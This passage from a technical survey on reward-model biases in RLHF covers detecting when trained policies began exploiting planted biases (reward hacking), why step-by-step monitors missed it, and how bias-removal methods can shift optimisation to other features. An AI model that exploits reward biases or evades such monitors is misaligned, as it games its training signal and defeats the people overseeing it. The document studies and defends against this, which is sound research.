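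Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy say their results indicate that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and widespread biases. The experiment supports this only for the first step of the search. If that step suggests a planted feature 90% of the time, and a suggested feature survives the later steps 60% of the time, the whole search finds it only 54% of the time. Measuring the rate for the whole search would require running it in full on reward models with planted biases, which would cost more, mainly because of the calls to the judge.

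The search also depends on its *audit distribution*, the fixed set of answers on which it examines the reward model. A feature that ordinary models rarely produce may never appear there, even if a policy would learn to produce it during long training. Refinement might still find such a feature, but the recall experiment didn't test this.

### Dating exploitation from training logs

CHERRL tests whether a detector can tell when a policy began to exploit a bias. Wang and colleagues gave several detectors a copy of the training log from each of the six runs in which hacking had occurred. Each copy included the step numbers, prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but left out the clean reward, the bonus and anything else that would reveal the planted feature or the reference onset.

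Wang and colleagues' own detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for reading answers, checking for known kinds of exploitation, running Python code and keeping track of hypotheses. It typically compares early and late answers to find a feature that may have spread, measures that feature at intermediate steps, and then narrows down when the spread began. Wang and colleagues compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with two simple monitors. Each monitor was given three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the policy's reasoning, and judged each step separately. One monitor was also given the scores.

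In the table, the total distance is the number of steps between the detector's estimates and the reference onsets, summed over the runs. The next column counts only the steps by which the estimates fall outside the range of onsets that the different thresholds produced.

| Detector | Total distance | Distance outside the range | Runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
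| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Monitor without scores | 217 (three runs) | 172 | 3 |
| Monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 255 | 3 |

The agents clearly learned something from the logs. The best agent's guesses were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, while guessing the same step for every run would give a total of at least 964. Of the 120 steps, 82 came from the format bias on VerInstruct, which has by far the widest range of possible onsets. On the other five runs, the agent was off by fewer than eight steps on average.

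It is less clear how much RHDA's special tools helped. With the same language model, RHDA's total error was 78 steps lower than Claude Code's. But RHDA was 88 steps closer on the lexical bias in VerInstruct, and Claude Code was 42 steps closer on the format bias. Wang and colleagues had also tried RHDA with a different language model on the VerInstruct lexical run during development, so the six runs weren't entirely new to its designers. In that trial, the agent found the exploitation but compared mainly the first and last steps, and it put the onset at step 631, the end of the run, when the exploitation was most obvious. The reference onset was step 116.

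Neither monitor flagged a problem in any of the three HealthBench runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to judging each step in isolation. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, and the problem becomes visible only when the phrase becomes common. Giving the monitors access to the scores didn't help. But the monitors also saw very little data. When 20% of answers have a feature, a sample of three has about an even chance of including it, and in a run of 631 steps, the samples are about 42 steps apart. RHDA processed about 16 times as much text as the monitors. Testing a monitor that judged steps separately but read more answers would show how much of the failure comes from the small sample.

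In the VerInstruct self-praise run, the monitors raised alarms 146 and 188 steps before the reference onset. The table lists these alarms as detections, but something else may have triggered them.

Wang and colleagues scored the detectors on timing and not on whether they identified the right bias. A detector can get the timing right but misidentify the bias. RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B dated the self-praise bias on HealthBench to within one step but described it as a formatting template. In the lexical run on the same dataset, it flagged the phrase "feel free" but labelled the behaviour self-praise. A developer who acted on these descriptions might correct the wrong part of the reward. Since the planted features are known, Wang and colleagues could grade the descriptions without new training runs.

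### From planted biases to other biases

Suppose a search finds eight of ten planted biases and then reports eight biases in a released reward model. We can infer that it missed about two only if the model's acquired biases are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the model had 20 more biases of a kind that the search never finds, the results would look the same.

Recall varies between the biases in these experiments, so a single recall figure would hide the differences. Influence scores found length labels more easily than sycophancy labels, and the monitors raised alarms only on VerInstruct. The samples are also small, so even if an agent raises an alarm on all six hacked runs, its true recall on runs like these could be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence.

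Experimenters also tend to plant biases they can describe in words, because they have to write a text pattern or instructions for a judge. An acquired bias may have no short description. A reward model might favour a vague mixture of tone, vocabulary and structure that its annotators happened to like, and a search that uses short descriptions might find only parts of it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy similarly found that a preference for quotations from named officials was part of a broader preference for invented details. The sycophancy bias in Min and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a bias with no short description, because its labels came from graded ratings and not a fixed pattern.

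The model trained on 52 fictional biases has the same limitation. *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks for words that training made more probable, found words connected to several of those biases, but the model's creators had written each bias out in plain language. Another problem is that people who both design a detector and plant the biases can easily favour the kinds it handles well. The model creators' blind audit avoided this because the teams that searched for the flaw hadn't chosen it.

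Methods that find biases need a separate test for false alarms. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an automated auditor examined language models with planted preferences, one for owls and one for the soft drink Fanta. In about 25% of sessions, it reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. If sessions are independent and one report is enough to flag a model, ten sessions would wrongly flag this bias about 94% of the time. The researchers therefore measured how often separate sessions found the same preference.

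A detector with good recall can still be misleading if biased models are uncommon. Suppose it catches 90% of biased models and raises a false alarm on 25% of the others. If one model in ten is biased, only 29% of its alarms are correct.

The CHERRL comparison can't measure a detector's false alarm rate, because hacking occurred in all six runs. A detector that always raised an alarm would have had no misses. Wang and colleagues had two runs without hacking but left them out of the comparison. Two would have been too few anyway, since a detector that raised no alarm on either could still have a false alarm rate of up to 78% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit below 10% would take about 30 runs without hacking, with no alarm on any of them.

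Only one of the three main experiments, by Min and colleagues, measured false alarms against known unaltered examples. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy reduced false alarms with strict statistical thresholds, fresh prompts and three different rewriting models. Ten of the 17 candidates in their final test passed for both the reward model and the judge. These checks protect against chance findings, but a rewriting model could still change something else whenever it adds the feature.

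False alarms are harder to count than misses. A method that fails to report a planted bias has certainly missed one, but a report of something nobody planted may describe an acquired bias. Min and colleagues had this problem when the original labels turned out to contain errors. Researchers can run the detector with and without the planted bias and ask people to check the reports that appear both times. They can also plant different biases in copies of one model, as in *Distill to Detect*, where a report about nuclear energy appeared for both models and so was unrelated to the planted biases about owls and Fanta.

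Tasks with exact answers avoid much of the difficulty. In arithmetic, a policy trained with a correct checker can't raise its reward without getting more answers right, so a detector that reports reward hacking in such a run is wrong. Researchers could introduce an error into the checker for half of the runs and measure the detector's recall and false alarms, though only for the kinds of error that such tasks allow.

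## Using planted biases to test methods that remove biases

Developers usually try to remove the biases they find. Planting a bias lets experimenters test whether a removal method works, because they know exactly which preference should disappear. They usually plant one bias in the training comparisons, train an ordinary reward model and a corrected one on the same data, and compare how much each still favours the feature that the planted bias rewards.

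### Penalising differences between groups

Wang and colleagues (not the CHERRL group) ran such a test in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They built 1,727 examples in which a user asks a question, suggests an answer and says they are unsure. They put "Yes, you are right." before 80% of the chosen replies and 20% of the rejected ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the chosen replies and some ordinary conversations, trained reward models on the pairs, and trained policies with PPO.

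Their correction adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -\text{mean} \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \lambda \, \text{MMD}(\text{scores with the phrase}, \text{scores without it})$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is computed by finding, within a family of smooth functions, the one whose average differs most between the two distributions, and squaring that difference. The penalty is zero if the two groups of scores have the same distribution. For a feature like length, the method sorts answers into bins and compares every pair of bins.

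The *unconditional* version compares all replies with the phrase to all replies without it. The *conditional* version makes this comparison separately within the chosen replies and within the rejected ones. The distinction matters because the phrase tends to appear in better replies in this dataset. Suppose chosen replies deserve 1 point and rejected ones 0. Replies with the phrase then deserve 0.8 on average, and those without it 0.2. To equalise the averages while still scoring quality correctly, the reward model would have to deduct 0.6 points for the phrase. The conditional penalty avoids this problem because quality doesn't vary with the phrase among the chosen replies or among the rejected ones.

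Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. Averaged over three PPO runs, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional correction and 19.78% with the conditional one.

This measure makes the apparently large fall hard to interpret. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, the three results would correspond to 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8% of answers containing it. At the other extreme, the last policy might always use the phrase on a fifth of the prompts and never on the others. The starting model's own rate also matters, because it had learned from replies that contained the phrase 80% of the time, and a reward model that neither favoured nor penalised the phrase would not change that tendency.

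The user's suggested answer in these prompts is also correct, so "Yes, you are right." is true. The experiment tests whether a correction can remove a phrase, which is easier than stopping a policy from endorsing false beliefs.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as well as bias. They filtered three sets of reviews so that every positive review was linked to a particular concept, such as food. They then trained reward models on the filtered data and used them to train policies that classify reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the policies' accuracy on reviews that mention a concept, with the size of the bias in brackets. A bias of zero means that mentioning the concept doesn't push the prediction either way. Each figure is an average over three concepts.

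| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Conditional correction | Unconditional correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% (13.9) | 98.6% (0.6) | 97.7% (3.8) |
| IMDB | 73.9% (18.2) | 57.6% (6.2) | 88.0% (11.7) |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% (9.9) | 82.4% (1.8) | 65.3% (2.3) |

Both corrections reduced the bias in all three datasets, but the conditional correction also lowered accuracy by 16 points on the IMDB film reviews. A classifier that guesses at random has no concept bias, so a lower bias score alone doesn't show that the reward has improved.

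### Separating causal and non-causal information

The MMD penalty works only if developers can name the bias. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a reward model that is meant to ignore irrelevant features without being told what they are. A language model first converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An encoder then splits the embedding into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and training shapes the two parts in four ways:

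- The reward model computes its score from the causal part alone.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold.
- A second network has to reconstruct the embedding from both parts together, so information that the causal part leaves out has to go into the non-causal part.
- A third network, the adversary, tries to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal part. Training reverses the sign of its gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make this prediction fail.

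It isn't obvious why this should remove a planted bias. A phrase that predicts which answer raters preferred helps the reward model, and it would also help the adversary if it were in the non-causal part, so both effects push the phrase into the causal part. Only the limit on information opposes them, and recording whether a phrase is present takes very little information.

Yang and colleagues tested the method with the prefix "Sure, here is the response:". They first trained the starting model on replies that had the prefix 80% of the time. Then they added the prefix to 80% of the chosen replies and 20% of the rejected ones in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. If they added it to chosen and rejected replies independently, only the chosen reply has the prefix in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected reply has it in 4%. By the earlier formula for turning a data correlation into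 a score, this 16-to-1 ratio gives the prefix a weight of about 2.8 points.

In the test data, chosen and rejected replies had the same probability, 0.3, of being given the prefix, so it no longer predicted the better reply. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better reply and how much this differed from the same type of model trained and tested without the prefix. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods. InfoRM also limits the information available to the reward model but doesn't split that information into two parts.

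| Reward model | Anthropic test data | Change | Four other benchmarks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 | 53.9% | −5.8 |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 | 56.9% | −3.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 | 57.3% | −2.5 |
| Factored | 70.6% | −1.7 | 61.2% | −1.1 |

The factored model lost the least accuracy, but reliance on the prefix probably doesn't explain the whole difference. With independent draws, 42% of the test pairs have the prefix on only one reply, and that reply is the worse one half the time. If the ordinary model always followed the prefix in those pairs and kept its original 70.6% accuracy on the rest, its accuracy would fall to 61.9%, but it fell to 59.2%. The planted prefix may also have damaged the model's ability to judge quality, because training teaches a model less about anything else once it can predict most labels from the prefix. Counterfactual pairs would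 measure the reliance on the prefix separately.

The prefix test also evaluates only the reward model, and accuracy on fixed pairs can poorly predict what a policy will learn. Yang and colleagues trained reward models for mathematics without a planted prefix. On five outside benchmarks, the ordinary reward model picked the better solution 83.0% of the time and InfoRM 82.5%. The starting policy got 80.0% of its final answers right. Training with the ordinary reward model raised this to 83.1%, but training with InfoRM lowered it to 49.9%.

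### Linear reliance and single-feature mitigation

Lamparth and colleagues study why a correction can look successful on a fixed set of answers and still fail after training. They first define how strongly a reward depends on a feature. Let $\Phi$ be the list of an answer's measured features, such as length and expressed confidence. The *linear reliance* of the proxy reward $\tilde r$ on those features is

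$$g = \left(\mathbb{E}[\Phi \Phi^\top]\right)^{-1} \mathbb{E}[\Phi \, \tilde r]$$

The averages are over the audit distribution. Each $g_i$ is a regression coefficient, the weight on feature $i$ in the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the reward model's scores.

A *single-feature mitigation* is any change to the reward that brings $g_i$ closer to zero for the targeted feature. The standard version subtracts the estimated contribution:

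$$\tilde r'(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) - g_i \, \phi_i(x,y)$$

On the audit distribution, this sets the reliance on feature $i$ to exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so an audit of that feature is guaranteed to pass.

A planted bias can reveal a bad estimate of $g_i$. Suppose the clean reward is quality, the planted bonus is 1 point per unit of length, and quality and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 on the audit distribution. A regression that includes length but omits quality gives length a coefficient of 1.3, because it attributes part of the effect of quality to length. Subtracting 1.3 points per unit of length therefore leaves a penalty of 0.3 points per unit. Experimenters can detect this error because they planted the bonus and know that the correct coefficient is 1.

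### How removing a length bias can raise confidence

Correcting one bias by exactly the right amount can make another worse. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed among the starting model's answers, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is −0.5, so longer answers tend to sound less confident, perhaps because hedging adds words. The reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1.

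With weights $c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the earlier formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^* \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Phi + \tfrac{1}{\beta} c^\top \Phi\right)$$

Completing the square shows that the result is another normal distribution with the same covariance and a mean of $\Sigma c / \beta$. Before the correction, the mean is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

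Length rises by 0.75 and confidence doesn't change. The reward does favour confidence, but the pressure for longer answers lowers it by the same amount. If the developers remove the length weight, the mean becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Length falls from +0.75 to −0.25, and confidence rises from 0 to +0.5 even though the weight on confidence never changed. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of failure *reward bias substitution* and describe it as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another.

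That description can mislead, because mean confidence would rise by the same 0.5, from −0.5 before the correction to 0 after it, even if the reward gave confidence no weight. The size of the rise depends on the weight removed from length and on the covariance, not on the weight for confidence. The weight for confidence does affect the final level, which equals the starting model's if that weight is zero and is higher if it is positive.

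Rescaling the scores can add to the effect. If training divides scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does within each group, removing length from the score gives whatever remains more influence. In this example, removing length lowers the standard deviation from 0.87 to 0.5, so with rescaling, confidence would rise by 1 instead of 0.5. Even if length and confidence were uncorrelated, removing length would increase the rise in confidence from 0.45 to 1. Real scores also vary with quality, which weakens the effect.

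### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the optimal policy for the original reward with the optimal policy for the corrected one. They check whether the average true reward changed and whether the average of another *spurious* feature changed. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are known.

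| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect on these measures | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Contaminated success is easy to mistake for success because the policy improves overall while a second bias gets worse. Overcorrection may occur because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker version would help, or because the feature carries useful information, so that removing even part of it does harm. Trying several strengths can help tell these causes apart.

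The class can also depend on the answers used to estimate $g$. Lamparth and colleagues call this audit-distribution sensitivity. In one of their simulations, shifting the targeted feature's average in the audit set changed a correction's class from contaminated success to harmful substitution, even though the reward model and starting policy stayed the same.

The classification counts a change in either direction as a shift to another bias. If length and confidence were positively correlated, removing a length bias would also lower confidence. Under the table's classes, that would be a contaminated success or a substitution, even though the policy had moved away from both biases. Researchers who use these classes should also report the direction of each change.

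### Why an audit cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the audit distribution can always distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed answers, correlations with length and any combination of such measures, even if the evaluators know the true reward of every audit answer.

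The proof constructs four situations that look identical in the audit but have different outcomes. Adding a third feature, quality, to the worked example can illustrate this. Let the true reward equal quality, and let the proxy reward equal quality plus length plus half of confidence. On the audit distribution, the three features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The developers correctly estimate the weight on length as 1 and remove it.

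Now suppose developers use this corrected reward to train four different starting models. The models differ only in how length varies with confidence and quality. Removing the length weight changes the average of each other feature by minus its covariance with length, so at $\beta = 1$ the results are:

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
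|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit answers are the same in all four rows, and so are their features, original scores, corrected scores and true rewards. Any calculation based on them must give the same result four times. (The original proof uses slightly different numbers, with a positive covariance between length and confidence.)

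The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. It also depends on an audit set that doesn't come from the starting model. Developers who know $\beta$ and sample their audit answers from the starting model can estimate both policies without training either. They can do this by reweighting the answers by the exponential factor, as Aouad and colleagues did in their scaling experiments. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception and treat it as a form of evaluation after optimisation.

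Reweighting quickly becomes impractical as optimisation gets stronger. In the two-feature example with $\beta = 1$, 1,000 reweighted answers are about as informative as 470 answers from the optimised policy. With $\beta = 0.25$, a million reweighted answers are only about as informative as six from the optimised policy, because nearly all the weight falls on a few extreme answers.

### Measuring after optimisation

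Researchers can tell the four situations apart by training one policy on the reward before the correction and another on the reward after it. They then compare the average true reward and the average of every other spurious feature in the two policies' answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to identify the situation. The proof is short because the situations are defined by changes in these same averages, so its practical value is in specifying what to measure.

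With an ordinary reward model, even a careful evaluation can rule out a shift only to the features that researchers measured. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing each correction on at least two starting models from different families.

Random variation complicates the comparison. A sensible rule is to ignore changes smaller than the margin of error, but checking many features will still produce false alarms. If 20 unaffected features each have an independent 5% chance of exceeding that margin, at least one will do so 64% of the time.

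### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and an existing Skywork reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. At $\lambda = 8$, a 200-token answer loses 16 points.

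| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level after training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the decline.

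Lamparth and colleagues classify this correction as harmful bias substitution because confidence rose while accuracy, their stand-in for the true reward, fell. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called it a success.

The mechanism is less certain. The reward model may favour confident answers, with a bias towards long answers holding confidence down, as in the worked example. But the penalties were fixed numbers, not estimates of how much the reward model relied on length, so they may have been too strong. Lamparth and colleagues note that some recent reward models give longer answers lower scores because their developers adjusted the training data, and they cite Skywork's developers as an example. If this reward model had no bias towards long answers to begin with, the penalty planted a bias towards short ones instead of removing a bias, and that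 alone could have raised confidence and cut out useful reasoning.

The same researchers also re-examined a published correction that fits a smooth curve to the relationship between score and length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. That calculation pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models all ended up with a negative correlation, which for three of them was further from zero than before. When the corrected scores were used for best-of-n selection, the length-adjusted win rate rose for two reward models and fell for two others, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 3.6 points for one.

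### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to establish successful mitigation by their standard:

- Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation.
- Twelve report that the policy improved but don't track a stated list of other spurious features, so contaminated success remains possible.
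- The other 13 don't measure the change in the policy's true reward.

The survey shows that the published evidence on the 30 corrections can't rule out a shift to another bias, particularly confidence, which none of the works measured in the trained policy. This doesn't mean that the corrections failed, since one of the five with a decline still improved the true reward with four of five reward models.

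### A planted test with two biases

To detect a shift from one planted bias to another, experimenters should plant at least two, and choose features that are correlated in the starting model's answers. Such pairs are easy to find. For example, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

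If the biases are explicit bonuses, experimenters can also switch either one off exactly. That provides a perfect correction for comparison, which is impossible with an acquired bias. With the same covariance and bonuses as in the two-feature example, and quality unrelated to either feature, training should give these averages:

| Reward used in training | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reward | 0 | 0 |
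| Clean reward with both bonuses | +0.75 | 0 |
| Length bonus switched off | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Confidence bonus switched off | +1 | −0.5 |

Suppose we then try to remove the length bias from the reward with both bonuses, using a correction method that has no access to the formula. If the resulting policy has a length of −0.25 and a confidence of +0.5, the method has worked as well as possible, and the extra confidence comes from the bias it didn't target. If length is −0.65 and confidence is +0.7, the method has overcorrected, subtracting 1.4 points per unit of length instead of 1. A test that recorded only the drop in length would rate the second result higher.

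As in any test of a safeguard, the planted biases should also lower the true reward, preferably on a task with exact answers. For example, experimenters could reward long worked solutions and confident statements on arithmetic problems, then count the correct final answers after training.

Training models on each reward takes far more compute than scoring a fixed test set. Comparing four reference rewards and one corrected reward, with four random seeds for each of two starting models, requires 40 training runs. Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment used 12. Best-of-n selection can screen out poor corrections first with little compute, but it only finds problems in answers the starting model already produces.

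## The biases reward models acquire on their own

Planted biases can stand in for acquired ones only if the two are alike. Acquired biases vary from question to question, tend to come in correlated groups, and can have opposite signs in different reward models. Some are preferences that nobody would think to plant. Others are partly right, because longer answers, for example, are sometimes better.

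### Measuring a bias that nobody planted

Researchers can measure a bias in an ordinary reward model with counterfactual pairs, but rewriting one feature often changes others.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates length bias with two answers about the benefits of exercise. The short one says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also names suitable exercises, recommends at least 30 minutes a day and uses more technical words. A reward model that scores the long answer higher could be rewarding its length, its extra information or its jargon.

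Reber and colleagues' double rewriting solves only part of this problem. Only one of the two rewrites adds words, so anything that comes with the extra words stays in the comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues use double rewriting and also ask people to judge the same pairs. If the long version is better because of its extra information, people should prefer it too, so a gap between the reward model's choices and people's is better evidence of bias than the score difference alone.

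A test can also use existing answers without rewriting them. For one of its tests, *BiasReducer* (2026) selects 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one is at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. These are natural answers with real human preferences, but a reward model that simply favoured short answers would get a perfect score.

### Reward models compared with people

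Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features, with 100 pairs for each: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness, which means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference dataset from the company Skywork. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows how often the reward models and the human majority preferred the version with more of the feature.

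| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below the human rate | About 50% |

The reward models' strongest preference, for structure, is hardly a bias on these questions, because people shared it. The models chose the jargon version slightly less than half the time, but people chose it far less often, so a test without people would have missed the models' bias toward jargon.

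Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a reward model's choice on a pair went against the human majority. It did so in 39.4% of cases overall, about 13% for structure, and more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. If reward models and people had chosen independently at the rates in the table, they would have disagreed on 49% of the jargon pairs. So on individual pairs, the reward models' choices about jargon had essentially no relationship to people's.

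Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. The paper scores agreement among the three judges as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a split one, so coin flips would average 75%. Agreement was 77.3% on jargon, 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length, so a majority vote on a single pair means little for these features. The overall rates are more reliable because noise in single votes partly averages out. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%, but the judges there were three of the authors, who presumably knew what the study was testing.

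By contrast, the language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. Still, a researcher planting a realistic sycophancy bias would have to decide which kind of reward model to imitate.

### Looking for the source in the training data

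Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork training data to find out where the preferences came from. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. If nothing else predicted which answer was preferred, the earlier formula for turning a data correlation into a score would give weights of about 0.64 points for structure and 0.18 for jargon.

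The jargon result is surprising because people rejected jargon in nearly four out of five controlled pairs. A plausible reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise. The controlled pairs separate the two, so people see technical words that add nothing. A reward model trained on ordinary answers may have learned to value the words themselves.

Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people on the controlled pairs and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. The difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because on average people slightly disfavoured answers with more of a feature, while the reward model favoured them.

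This suggests that the data caused the biases, but the study did not include a reward model trained on data without the imbalance. Reward models may also get some of their preferences from the language models they are built from. That would be consistent with the small skew for jargon in the data and the large gap between reward models and people.

To correct the biases, the researchers added counterexamples in which only the rejected answer has the feature, as in *RewardExplainer*, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. This amounts to planting the opposite bias. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were larger than the margin of error. For structure, where the reward models had already matched people, disagreement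 rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That rise could be chance, but penalising a feature that people like would also be expected to increase disagreement.

### Length bias in both directions

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, and their results show why the term "length bias" covers more than one preference. Three of the models are from Skywork's second generation, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model that the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

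For many grade-school math problems, the researchers collected one wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and one correct answer of similar length, averaging 171. They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one whether or not the correct answer is padded.

The first two columns of the table show how often the correct answer won. The last two give the correlation between score and length, first across all answers in RewardBench 2, a newer general benchmark, then among answers to the same prompt in AlpacaEval.

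| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | Correlation, RewardBench 2 | Correlation, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.61 | +0.17 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | +0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.47 | +0.09 |

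The DeBERTa model has the classic bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at equal length, but it usually picks the right answer when padding has made that answer longer. The four newer models have the opposite problem, and padding the right answer lowers their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting for length bias when they curated the training data. The padding may also have introduced mistakes or made the solutions harder to follow, which would explain part of the drop.

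On RewardBench 2, scores correlate positively with answer length for all five models. This doesn't contradict the mathematics result, because the correlation mixes different prompts and doesn't hold quality fixed, so it includes cases where the longer answer is better. Depending on the column, the Allen AI model could be described as having a bias toward length, almost no length bias, or a strong bias against length. A claim that a reward model has a length bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it is based on.

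### Biases that a linear correction can reduce

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases, and they sorted them by how well a simple correction worked. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long vector $h$ before it computes the score. The researchers average this vector over answers with the feature, average it over answers without the feature, and take the difference. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $p$, called a *linear probe*. The correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

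$$h' = h - \gamma \, (p^\top h) \, p$$

The strength $\gamma$ is 1 for complete removal. In most reward models the last step is linear. As Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes it, the score is $w^\top h$ plus a constant, where $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. Substituting $h'$ gives

$$r' = r - \gamma \, (w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

The correction subtracts a term that grows with how strongly the vector expresses the feature. This is like switching off a planted bonus, except that the researchers have to estimate the feature from examples. If longer examples also contain more information, $p$ will partly represent information.

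The correction worked fairly well for three biases. *Uncertainty bias* is a preference for direct answers over hedged ones, which the researchers tested by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. *Position bias* means that accuracy depends on where the correct answer appears in a list of options. The table shows the range across the five reward models before and after complete removal.

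| Bias | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Accuracy gap between padded and concise correct answers | 7.5 to 34.2 points | 0.8 to 6.4 points |
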